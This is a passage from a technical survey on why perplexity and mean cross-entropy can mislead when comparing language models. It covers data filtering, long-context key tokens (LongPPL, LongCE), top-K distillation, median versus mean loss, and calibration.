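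It is harder to say which domains matter for benchmarks. Among *Paloma*'s six models, those with lower perplexity on C4 tended to do better on HellaSwag's everyday texts (a rank correlation of −0.77 between perplexity and score), while those with lower perplexity on RedPajama, a more varied corpus, tended to do worse (0.94). No single source's perplexity tracked performance on all eight benchmarks. There were only six models, and their benchmark rankings changed considerably between checkpoints, so these figures mainly show how much the correlation can depend on the validation set.

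Validation loss can rise while benchmark scores improve even when the validation set is "high-quality" text. Many developers train a classifier to distinguish a trusted collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that look most like the trusted collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained 350-million-parameter models on data filtered this way. As filtering became stricter, accuracy on the ARC-Easy benchmark generally rose, but loss on the trusted collection usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the collections, it ended up higher than with no filtering.

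The classifier ranks documents by how common their type is in the trusted collection divided by how common it is on the web. Suppose explanatory articles make up 20% of the trusted collection and 10% of the web, while exam questions make up 2% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 20, so a strict filter keeps the exam questions and drops the articles, even though the trusted collection has ten times as many articles. When Nait Saada and colleagues split one trusted collection into ten parts by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part, which was also the closest to the ARC-Easy benchmark, and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part.

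Stricter filtering eventually lowers accuracy as well. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, kept the amount of training data constant and found that average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as filtering became stricter.

### Word overlap between corpus and benchmark

Some of the gain from data selection may come simply from filtering on word frequencies. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) replaced the reference model's perplexity with a score based on how common a text's words are. On Dolma, this filter was much faster than perplexity filtering and gave better benchmark results.

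Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested how well word frequencies alone predict benchmark scores. Let Q(w) be the share of a benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) the share in the training corpus. Their measure is the cross-entropy between the two:

overlap score = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

A lower score means a closer match. The calculation doesn't use word order or a language model. Nearly every benchmark word occurs in every corpus tested, so the score depends on how often each corpus uses those words.

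They trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on several corpora, including C4 and two newer collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. For the largest models, the overlap score put these three corpora in the same order as the benchmark results on all ten benchmarks. Two of them show that this isn't just a ranking of corpora by general quality:

| | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, overlap score (bits) | 11.19 | 11.55 | 11.65 |
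| ARC-Easy, accuracy | 73.7% | 70.2% | 60.8% |
| HellaSwag, overlap score (bits) | 11.21 | 11.06 | 11.04 |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 46.6% | 48.5% | 49.0% |

FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational pages, is best for science questions and worst for everyday stories. With only three corpora, though, many other differences between them could produce the same order. Kim and colleagues therefore also changed the overlap within a single corpus. They kept the 20% of documents that best matched the word frequencies of seven target benchmarks, and compared them with a random sample of the same corpus. These are the average accuracies for FineWeb-Edu over three training seeds:

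| Model | Documents | Seven target benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34B | random | 59.12% | 42.60% |
| | matched | 61.85% | 43.40% |
| 3.33B | random | 62.80% | 44.85% |
| | matched | 64.64% | 45.61% |

Scores on the target benchmarks rose by 2.7 and 1.8 points at the two model sizes, well outside the variation between seeds. Scores on the other benchmarks rose by 0.8 points at both sizes, which is within or close to that variation. Test questions copied into the training data explain little of the effect. On DCLM, the 1.34B model gained 4.1 points on the target benchmarks, and it still gained 3.4 after Kim and colleagues removed training documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark.

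Part of the rise in a benchmark average after pruning may therefore come from training text whose word frequencies are closer to those of the tests. The model does improve on those tests, but there is little reason to expect the same gain on tasks with a different vocabulary. This closer match could explain some of Ankner and colleagues' gain on the Pile, where pruning shifted the data towards general web text and performance on the symbolic tasks got worse. However, they didn't select documents by comparing them with the benchmarks, and their gains extend over many tasks. Comparing each task's gain with its change in word overlap would help show how much of the improvement is general.

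The word-frequency overlap score failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Nearly all of Kim and colleagues' evidence comes from base models answering without solved examples in the prompt.

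## Long documents: the few tokens that depend on distant context

Overall perplexity can hide a large change in a few tokens of every document. This matters most for long texts. A model that reads 32,000 tokens should use a name from the first page when it predicts the last, but most words on the last page are predictable from the sentences just before them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that low perplexity on very long inputs may therefore reflect only how well a model handles nearby text.

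### How much context most tokens need

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, gave three open models only the end of texts that were up to 7,000 tokens long. They started with the last 32 tokens and added more until the model confidently predicted the correct next token. In 75 to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. They included only tokens that the model got right with the full text, which left out the hardest ones. When they compared whole predicted distributions rather than top choices, the models needed more context, though short contexts still dominated.

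Distant text helps many tokens, but most of the improvements may be small. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the context lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the gain from distant text on US government reports in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* Most tokens gained less than 0.5 nats, and fewer than 10% gained more than 2 nats.

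Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a document depend on distant text. Model A uses that text and gives the right token a probability of 0.8, while model B ignores it and gives 0.05. On all other tokens the models are equally good:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss on the 99% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean loss on the 1% | 0.22 | 3.00 |
| Mean loss on all tokens | 1.982 | 2.010 |
| Perplexity on all tokens | 7.26 | 7.46 |
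| Perplexity on the 1% | 1.25 | 20 |

Model B fails at nearly everything that requires distant context, yet its perplexity is only 2.8% higher. If its loss on the other 99% of tokens were 0.03 nats lower, it would have the lower perplexity of the two. At 3 nats, a few tokens can't dominate the average, although they could if their losses were extremely high.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a model can make a mistake that barely changes its mean loss. Their proof covers most common transformer designs and concerns copying strings of zeros and ones. If a model confidently and correctly copies one string at every length, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly, and the difference in mean loss shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. For example, a model might copy 1,000 zeros correctly but fail on 999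 zeros followed by a one. If it gives the final one a probability of 0.001, that bit has a loss of 6.9 nats but adds only 0.007 nats to the mean.

### Key tokens and LongPPL

Fang and colleagues first used LongEval, a test in which the model has to find one line in a long list and repeat the number on it. The standard answer is a full sentence, so they could separate the tokens of the number from the rest:

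| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Perplexity, number | Perplexity, rest of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| | 28,000 | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| | 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Accuracy collapsed with longer prompts, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence barely moved.

Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues compute how much the distant text helps with each token:

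long-short difference = ln P(token | full context) − ln P(token | last K tokens)

In the main experiments K is 4,096. A key token must have a difference above 2, meaning that the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable. It must also have a log-probability above −2 with the full context, which is a probability of at least 0.135. Here are some invented cases from the end of a long report:

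| Token | Probability, full context | Probability, last K tokens | Difference | Key token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen (named on page 3) | 0.70 | 0.01 | 4.2 | yes |
| confirmed | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | no |
| Thursday | 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.2 | no |

"Thursday" depends on distant text, but it is hard to predict even with that text. On LongEval, the difference alone separated the number from the rest of the answer with 85.6% accuracy, and using both conditions raised the accuracy to 98.2%.

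LongPPL is the exponential of a model's mean loss on the key tokens only. A separate, strong model selects these tokens, because a model that selected its own would favor the ones it already predicts well. When Fang and colleagues had nine models each select their own key tokens, eight of them had a LongPPL between 1.64 and 1.75, too close together to distinguish the models.

### Correlation with long-context benchmarks

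Fang and colleagues measured perplexity and LongPPL for these nine open models on 50 government reports. They compared the results with the models' scores on LongEval and two broader benchmarks, LongBench and RULER. LongBench includes summarizing documents and answering questions about them, while RULER consists of artificial retrieval and tracing tasks. A good measure should have a correlation near −1 with these scores, since lower perplexity should mean higher scores.

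| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, gradual weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL, no minimum probability | −0.34 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

With nine models, the correlation with LongBench scores has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to 0.6 for ordinary perplexity and −0.99 to −0.82 for LongPPL. These results support LongPPL's advantage much more strongly than the claim that ordinary perplexity is useless. The models also use several different tokenisers, which makes their perplexities per token hard to compare. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yarn-7B and Mistral-7B share a tokeniser and have similar perplexities (4.17 and 4.25), yet their LongPPLs are 3.67 and 2.68.

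The last row of the table is a little worrying because LongPPL is hardly better than ordinary perplexity without the minimum probability. Leaving out hard tokens therefore matters as much as finding tokens that depend on distant text. Fang and colleagues did not test the minimum probability without the long-short difference.

LongPPL also doesn't fix how perplexity treats confidence. Veličković and colleagues argue that, apart from the problem with averaging, perplexity can favour a less accurate model if its confidence better matches its accuracy. Suppose each key token has two possible values. A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a loss of 0.50 nats per key token, while a model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.70.

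There is little reason to use LongPPL on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out the reasoning for a problem and found rank correlations of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. The reasoning chains were short, so this comparison was outside LongPPL's intended use.

### 26 architectures trained on the same data

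In August 2026, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, published a test without the differences in tokeniser and training text. They pretrained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, then adapted each to long inputs with the same 10 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in four design choices that save computation or stabilise training:

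- rescaling the vectors that the attention mechanism compares
- making attention heads share their stored keys and values
- limiting three-quarters of the layers to a window of 4,096 tokens
- pretraining on stretches of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192

Scores on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 with inputs of 32,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues then asked which measurements could have predicted these scores. R² is the share of the variation in HELMET scores that each one accounts for:

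| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of long-context training | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on WikiText, the best of 11 held-out sets | 0.39 |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| HELMET with 8,000-token inputs, before long-context training | 0.32 |
| Number of the four design choices present | 0.67 |

The loss on long texts was the worst predictor, partly because the models were so similar before the adaptation that their losses differed little. The differences in HELMET scores were real, however, since changing only the random starting parameters shifted long-context scores by an average of just 7.7% of their range. More training didn't remove the gap either. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long-context training than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

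LongPPL tracked HELMET scores much better than the ordinary losses did. The published scores for the 26 models give a correlation of −0.81 (R² = 0.65). But LongPPL seems to penalise windowed attention too heavily. All 15 models with windowed layers have a LongPPL above 4.2 and all 11 without them are below 3.9, yet the best windowed model scores higher on HELMET than nine of those 11. The correlations within the two groups are −0.78 and −0.62, so the overall correlation isn't due only to the difference between the groups.

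### LongCE

Fang and colleagues turned the same comparison into a training loss, LongCE. Each token's weight is

w = min(P(token | full context) / P(token | last K tokens), 5)

and the loss is the average of −w ln P(token | full context). A token that distant text makes three times as probable gets a weight of 3, and one that it doesn't affect gets a weight of 1. The model being trained computes both probabilities, so LongCE needs no separate evaluator.

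They used LongCE to adapt existing models to inputs of 32,000 tokens. These are the scores after 200 steps, with cross-entropy first and LongCE second:

| Model and training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, books, other position method | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, arXiv papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
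| Mistral-7B, arXiv papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, arXiv papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |

LongCE scored higher in all 15 comparisons, but the size of the gain varies a lot. Every LongEval score is a multiple of 2, so the test probably has only about 50 questions, which would give the 22-point gain a standard error of roughly 9 points. In the first row, the LongBench gain came mostly from questions about documents, summaries and retrieval, while code completion didn't change.

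The extra pass over truncated text made training 79% slower. But 100 steps of LongCE still take less time than 200 steps of cross-entropy, and in the first row they gave higher scores on all three benchmarks (27.2, 46 and 48.3).

Fang and colleagues don't report ordinary perplexity for the models they trained, so we don't know whether LongCE raised it. On six benchmarks with short inputs, the average was 36.9% with either loss. In theory perplexity should rise somewhat, because the weight depends on which token came next. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 given the full context, and 0.3 and 0.7 given the truncated one. Their weights are 2 and 0.57. If these weights are held constant, the prediction that minimises the loss is 0.84 and 0.16, which raises perplexity at that position from 1.96 to 2.31. The new prediction would make the weights even more unequal and push the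 model further in the same direction. Where distant text makes no difference, all weights are 1 and the best prediction stays the same, so most of a document should be unaffected. Two hundred training steps are also too few for the model to get close to minimising the loss.

### Dependence on context and difficulty

LongCE differs from focal loss and MiLe Loss because a token's weight doesn't depend on how hard the token is. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, give an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the character Melquíades reappears after an absence of 10,000 tokens. From their losses we can work out the weights that LongCE and focal loss (with g = 1) would give:

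| Token | Loss, 32,000-token context | Loss, 8,000-token context | LongCE weight | Focal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspired | 8.75 | 8.49 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| one | 4.54 | 4.40 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mel | 3.76 | 4.84 | 2.94 | 0.98 |
| qu | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1.84 | 0.02 |

Focal loss gives almost the same weight to "inspired", "one" and "Mel", although distant text helps only with "Mel". It gives almost no weight to "qu", which the model predicts easily only because the name appeared earlier. MiLe Loss would have the same problem, since high entropy doesn't show whether the missing information is earlier in the document or nowhere in it. Rho-1 also compares two losses, but they come from two models given the same context.

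Helm and colleagues weight tokens by the absolute difference between the two losses, so a token also counts for more if the distant text made it harder to predict. They extended Llama-3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by training it on books. Some versions dropped low-scoring tokens from the loss entirely:

| Tokens in the loss | Scored by | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | | 63.44 | 44.37 | 89.87 |
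| Top 20% | model in training | 60.24 | 46.48 | 90.42 |
| Top 40% | original model | 63.73 | 45.09 | 90.37 |
| Top 40%, only where distant text helps | original model | 59.27 | 43.79 | 85.26 |

The best long-context scores came with a 3.2-point drop on MMLU, whose questions are short. The first 8,000 tokens of each book extract have no distant text before them, so they all scored zero and the model never trained on them. When the original model was used to score tokens instead, these tokens could still enter the loss, and the MMLU drop disappeared. The long-context gains are modest, at most 2.1 points on LongBench and 0.6 on RULER, and Helm and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs.

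Training only on tokens that benefit from distant text (the last row) was worse than equal weights on all three benchmarks, which is the most direct evidence against it. Helm and colleagues explain that loss falls slightly as a text goes on, so this rule selects many tokens that gain almost nothing from the distant part. It also leaves out tokens that the model still needs to learn from nearby text. LongCE avoids both problems by adding weight only to tokens that gain a lot and keeping the other weights near 1.

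## Distillation from a teacher's top few tokens: a lower median loss and a higher mean

Mean loss can also mislead by being too sensitive to a few tokens. LongPPL deals with tokens whose failures barely change the mean. In top-K distillation, by contrast, a small share of tokens with extreme losses raises the mean, even though the loss on a typical token falls.

### Learning from a shortened list

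Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The target at each position is the teacher's whole distribution over the next token, instead of only the token that came next as in ordinary training. The loss is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence from that distribution to the student's prediction, so a student that matched its teacher exactly would have the same perplexity.

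Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing the teacher's whole distribution at each position for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Developers therefore often keep only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. The student then minimises the loss by matching the rescaled distribution, which gives every other token a probability of zero.

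Suppose the teacher's next-token probabilities for a context are exactly right: five tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and 200 others have 0.001 each. With K = 5, the targets for the top five become 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.075 and 0.05. If training stops while the student still gives the 200 other tokens a total of 1% instead of 20%, its loss is 0.21 nats lower than the teacher's on each of the top five tokens, but 9.9 nats instead of 6.9 on each of the others. One of the top five comes next 80% of the time, so the median loss falls from 1.61 to 1.40 nats, but the mean rises by 0.43 nats.

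The student has a lower median loss than the teacher here, although it has no extra information about the text. This is possible because median loss is not a proper scoring rule. If a token has a true probability of 0.6, a model can bring its median loss in that context close to zero by assigning the token a probability near 1.

### Students trained on simple stories

Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, measured this effect with small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of stories in simple language. They trained a teacher of 34 million parameters with cross-entropy on about 2 billion tokens. They then trained students of the same size and design for the same number of steps, changing only K. To judge quality, they had each model continue 200 story openings, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated every continuation from 1 to 5. The 95th percentile in their results is the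 loss that only 5% of tokens exceed:

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, K = 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, K = 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, K = 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

From full distillation to K = 5, perplexity rose by 24%, from 4.43 to 5.52, while the judge's rating went up. The gain in rating is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.24. The K = 5 student's lead over its teacher could be due to noise. All the scores are close to 2 out of 5, so the models being compared all write fairly poor stories.

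Tokens with a loss above 10 nats make up 0.4% of the text for the teacher and 2.9% for the K = 5 student. They contribute at least 0.29 nats to the student's mean loss of 1.708. Guo and colleagues also found that between step 25,000 and the end of training, this student's median loss fell from 0.73 to 0.53 nats, but its 99th percentile barely changed, from 13.4 to 13.7. So the student mostly failed to learn the rare tokens, rather than learning them and then getting worse.

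The sampling method may explain much of the judge's preference. Guo and colleagues sampled each token from the model's 40 most probable ones, at a temperature of 0.8. Tokens outside the top 40 could never appear, so most of the K = 5 student's bad tail couldn't affect its stories. That student's training target is also exactly the distribution that top-five sampling from the teacher produces. The fully distilled student might have written equally good stories if restricted to its own top five tokens, with no rise in perplexity. Because all the models used the same sampling settings, we can't tell from the scores whether the K = 5 student learned better or just learned to sample more cautiously.

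Mean loss again rose while median loss fell in a larger experiment, with a 355-million-parameter teacher and 150-million-parameter students trained on educational web pages. The mean rose from 3.55 nats with full distillation to 4.20 with K = 5, nearly doubling perplexity, while the median fell from 2.85 to 2.39, below the teacher's 2.46. There are no judge scores for these models. When Guo and colleagues repeated the story experiment with a different attention mechanism, the judge's rating rose by only 0.065 from full distillation to K = 5.

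### Where mean loss ranks models correctly

For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained story models without distillation, at two sizes and three learning rates, and saved each model at three points in training. Across these 18 checkpoints, ranking by mean loss almost exactly matched the judge's ranking (a rank correlation of −0.977, where −1 would be perfect). Across the 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, the correlation was only −0.186 for mean loss, but −0.911 for median loss.

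Mean and median loss ranked 96% of checkpoint pairs the same way without distillation, and 51% in the distillation group. Mean loss is therefore a good guide when models differ only in size, learning rate and training duration, because all parts of the loss distribution then tend to improve together. Any percentile from the 10th to the 80th, not just the median, ranked the distilled models far better than the mean did. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and 95th percentile along with the mean, and looking more closely when they disagree.

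The 15 checkpoints behind these correlations aren't fully independent, because they come from five training runs, four of which differ only in K. If lowering K improves the judge's rating for any reason, including more cautious sampling, the rating will track the median loss but not the mean.

### Fine-tuning on invented facts

Mean and median loss can also diverge without any change to the loss function. Guo and colleagues made up 120 facts about fictional entities and wrote 30 questions about each fact. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20 of the questions per fact for 12 epochs and tested it on the other 10 questions per fact.

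Mean loss on the correct answers reached its minimum of 0.216 nats at epoch 4, then rose by 60%, to 0.346. By that measure the model was overfitting badly, but the share of questions it got wrong rose only from 12.3% to 15.2%, and the median loss was close to zero and still falling.

Most of the 20 test questions with the highest losses at epoch 12 were fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____" (answer: "Skyhold"). The model tended to put a question mark in the blank, although it correctly answered differently worded questions about the same facts. A few confident mistakes about format therefore raised the mean loss.

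Across the 12 epochs, the share of wrong answers had a correlation of 0.84 with median loss and only 0.27 with mean loss. Yet the mean was the better guide to when to stop training. It was lowest at epoch 4, when accuracy was best, while the median was lowest at epoch 12. The median's high correlation comes largely from the first few epochs, when accuracy and both losses improved quickly. After that, accuracy slowly got worse while the median kept falling and the mean rose out of proportion to the lost accuracy.

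### Accuracy, confidence and curves of equal perplexity

To work out how much accuracy an overconfident model needs before perplexity favours it, Veličković and colleagues consider a question with two possible answers and a model that always has the same confidence c in its choice. If it is right a share a of the time, its mean loss is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.500 nats. One that is right 85% of the time and 97% confident has a loss of 0.552 nats, so choosing by perplexity would select the less accurate model. For a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. Refitting the second model's temperature to lower its confidence to 85% would reduce its loss to 0.423 nats and reverse the ranking.

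We can also fix the loss at some value L and solve for the accuracy that a model needs at each level of confidence:

a = [L + ln(1 − c)] / [ln(1 − c) − ln c]

Plotted against confidence, this gives a curve of equal perplexity. Here are some points on the curve through the first model, with L = 0.500:

| Confidence | Accuracy needed for the same perplexity |
|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 82.0% |
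| 97% | 86.5% |
| 99% | 89.3% |
| 99.9% | 92.8% |

A model below the curve has worse perplexity than the first model, even if it is right more often. The accuracy needed to match the first model approaches 100% as confidence does, because one wrong answer given with complete certainty makes the loss infinite.

Perplexity can also improve as accuracy falls if the starting model is underconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident has a loss of 0.551 nats. One that is right 77% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.542 nats, so its perplexity is lower even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

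Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and compared its perplexity with its performance at many points during training. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, lower perplexity went with better performance (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident. Choosing a model by perplexity seems most likely to pick the wrong one when the test text differs from the training text, because a model can then stay confident while making many more mistakes.

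Their theorem about copying strings of bits, where a mistake barely changes the mean loss, makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with compact position embeddings, a technical condition that most designs in common use meet.
- It always outputs the bit it considers more probable, and no probability it computes falls below some tiny positive floor.
- There is an infinite string of which it correctly copies the first N bits for every N, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below 1/2.

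Then for any ε > 0 and every large enough N, the model miscopies some string of N bits even though its mean loss on that string is below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model copies the infinite string with complete certainty, γ is zero, and the mean loss on these miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof changes one bit of a long string. If the string is long enough, that bit influences the model's predictions so little that the model writes out the original string instead of the changed one. Tests with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B broadly followed this pattern, although Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes predicted the end of the line too early. Median loss would be even worse at detecting such an error, since one wrong bit in a thousand doesn't affect it.

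### Splitting cross-entropy into ranking and confidence

If confidence can hide differences in accuracy, it would help to measure the two separately. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, do this by looking at where the correct token stands in the model's ranking of the vocabulary. Let p(e) be the share of positions at which exactly e tokens rank above the correct one. Let Q(e) be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the correct token at those positions, let C be the sum of all the Q(e), and let q(e) = Q(e)/C. Then

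cross-entropy = −Σ p(e) ln p(e) + Σ p(e) ln [p(e)/q(e)] − ln C

The first part is the entropy of the ranks and depends only on how the model ranks the tokens. The other two depend on the probabilities. One measures how well the model's confidence fits its own pattern of errors, and the other measures how much probability it gives to correct tokens overall. The split is exact because the logarithm of Q(e) is the average log-probability at rank e.

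In the two-answer example, Q is c for the first rank and 1 − c for the second, so C = 1 and the last part is zero:

| | 80% right, 80% confident | 85% right, 97% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking part | 0.500 | 0.423 |
| Confidence parts | 0 | 0.129 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.552 |

The more accurate model does better on the ranking part, and its worse total comes from the confidence parts. The same split would be useful for distilled students. In the example with five likely tokens and 200 unlikely ones, the student ranks the tokens in the same order as the teacher, so the extra 0.43 nats all come from the confidence parts. A real student may also rank rare tokens worse, because its targets contain no information about their order. Guo and colleagues' percentiles can't show how much of the higher mean comes from ranking and how much from confidence.

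Yan and colleagues measured the three parts of cross-entropy in 32 models with 14 million to about 70 billion parameters. Only the ranking part fell steadily with model size, roughly following a power law. It made up nearly 90% of cross-entropy in the smallest models and less in larger ones, and they think this shrinking share explains why loss falls more slowly than expected at very large scales. The evidence for this is modest, because a power law fit the ranking part only slightly better than it fit cross-entropy on Wikipedia text (explaining 86% of the variation, compared with 84%), and the models came from families with different tokenisers and training data.

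The ranking part is not a complete measure of accuracy either. It is lowest when the correct token always has the same rank, so a model that always ranked the correct token second would score as well as one that always ranked it first. Yan and colleagues also propose adding a confidence penalty to the training loss, but they give no results for a model trained this way.

### Larger students and the missing tail

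Anshumann and colleagues' experiments are a stronger test of top-K distillation. They trained students of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with Llama-3-8B as the teacher. They tested the students on standard benchmarks without solved examples, and had another model judge their answers to instructions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

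| Training | Loss | Calibration error | Benchmark average | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.37 | 0.3 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.50 | 4.7 | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.40 | 1.8 | 57.1 | 60.6 |
| 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2 | 57.5 | 65.6 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2 | 57.5 | 62.2 |

Distillation from the top 12 tokens raised perplexity by 14% over ordinary training but also raised the benchmark average by 1 point. Full distillation did better than top-12 distillation on both measures, so the benchmark gain seems to come from having a teacher, despite the missing tail. The judge also preferred the fully distilled student to the top-12 student, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found with stories. The two experiments differ in model size, data, judge and task, so they can't show which difference explains the opposite results. The larger experiment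 is more relevant to models that people use.

Distillation can preserve the tail with only a few tokens if they are sampled. In the "12 sampled tokens" version, Anshumann and colleagues drew tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so rare tokens occasionally appeared in the targets and the targets matched the full distribution on average. These targets took about as much storage as the top 12, and the student trained on them came within 0.01 nats of full distillation and was well calibrated.

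A heavy tail is a fault in a model that needs to give accurate probabilities. The top-12 student's confidence was off by 4.7 points on average, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise found that students trained only on the teacher's top token were overconfident, while those trained on its full distribution were well calibrated. The tail also matters for text with many rare words. The K = 5 story student's 99th-percentile loss was 13.7 nats, so at one position in a hundred it gave the actual next token a probability of about one in 900,000 or lower. Guo and colleagues agree that mean loss is the right measure when the goal is to predict rare tokens or give accurate probabilities.

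Some versions of top-K distillation give the tail too much probability instead of too little. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) studies a version that also rescales the student's probabilities over the K tokens before the comparison, so the loss depends only on the ratios between those tokens. Suppose the teacher gives its top four tokens 80% of the probability in total. A student that gives them 40%, in the same proportions, has a loss of zero and receives no gradient to correct the difference, although its divergence from the teacher over the whole vocabulary is 0.335 nats.

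When Khanbayov and Kurban distilled a student from only the teacher's top 256 tokens, with no cross-entropy term, it gave 7.8% of its probability to tokens outside that set. The teacher gave them 2.2%, and a student distilled from the full distribution gave them 4.7%. Adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss reduced the first student's share to 5.4%. Truncation doesn't always raise perplexity, however. With two of five teachers, distilling from the top 1,024 tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than using the full distribution.

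The missing tokens can matter even when their total probability is tiny. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) distilled a 9-billion-parameter model from two teachers, one for calling software tools and one for answering directly. On questions that needed a direct answer, the second teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability, but the token that starts a tool call was among them on only 0.4% of prompts. The teacher would almost never call a tool there, but the student had no way to learn this because the token was missing from the comparison.

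As a result, the student called tools unnecessarily in 14.2% of these cases. When Shen and colleagues restored that one token at every position of the direct answers, the rate fell to 3.7%, but the share of necessary calls the student made also fell, from 91.5% to 79.1%.

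## Fine-tuning losses that give unlikely tokens less weight

Several recent fine-tuning losses are designed to give unlikely tokens less weight, whereas top-K distillation neglects them as a side effect of saving storage. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer continues training a base model on prompts with example answers, normally with cross-entropy. In mathematics, a loss that discounts unlikely tokens raised one model's average accuracy from 18% to 32%. We might have expected such a loss to make fine-tuning worse, since MiLe Loss improved pretraining slightly by giving uncertain positions more weight.

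### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token. The loss is

−sg(q(v)) ln q(v)

where sg marks a stop-gradient. They call the method Dynamic Fine-Tuning and note that it inverts focal loss, which multiplies by a power of 1 − q(v).

The gradient of ln q(v) is the gradient of q(v) divided by q(v). The weight cancels the division, so what remains is minus the gradient of q(v), exactly as for the loss 1 − q(v). Here is how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the token that came next:

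| Probability of the token | Cross-entropy | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

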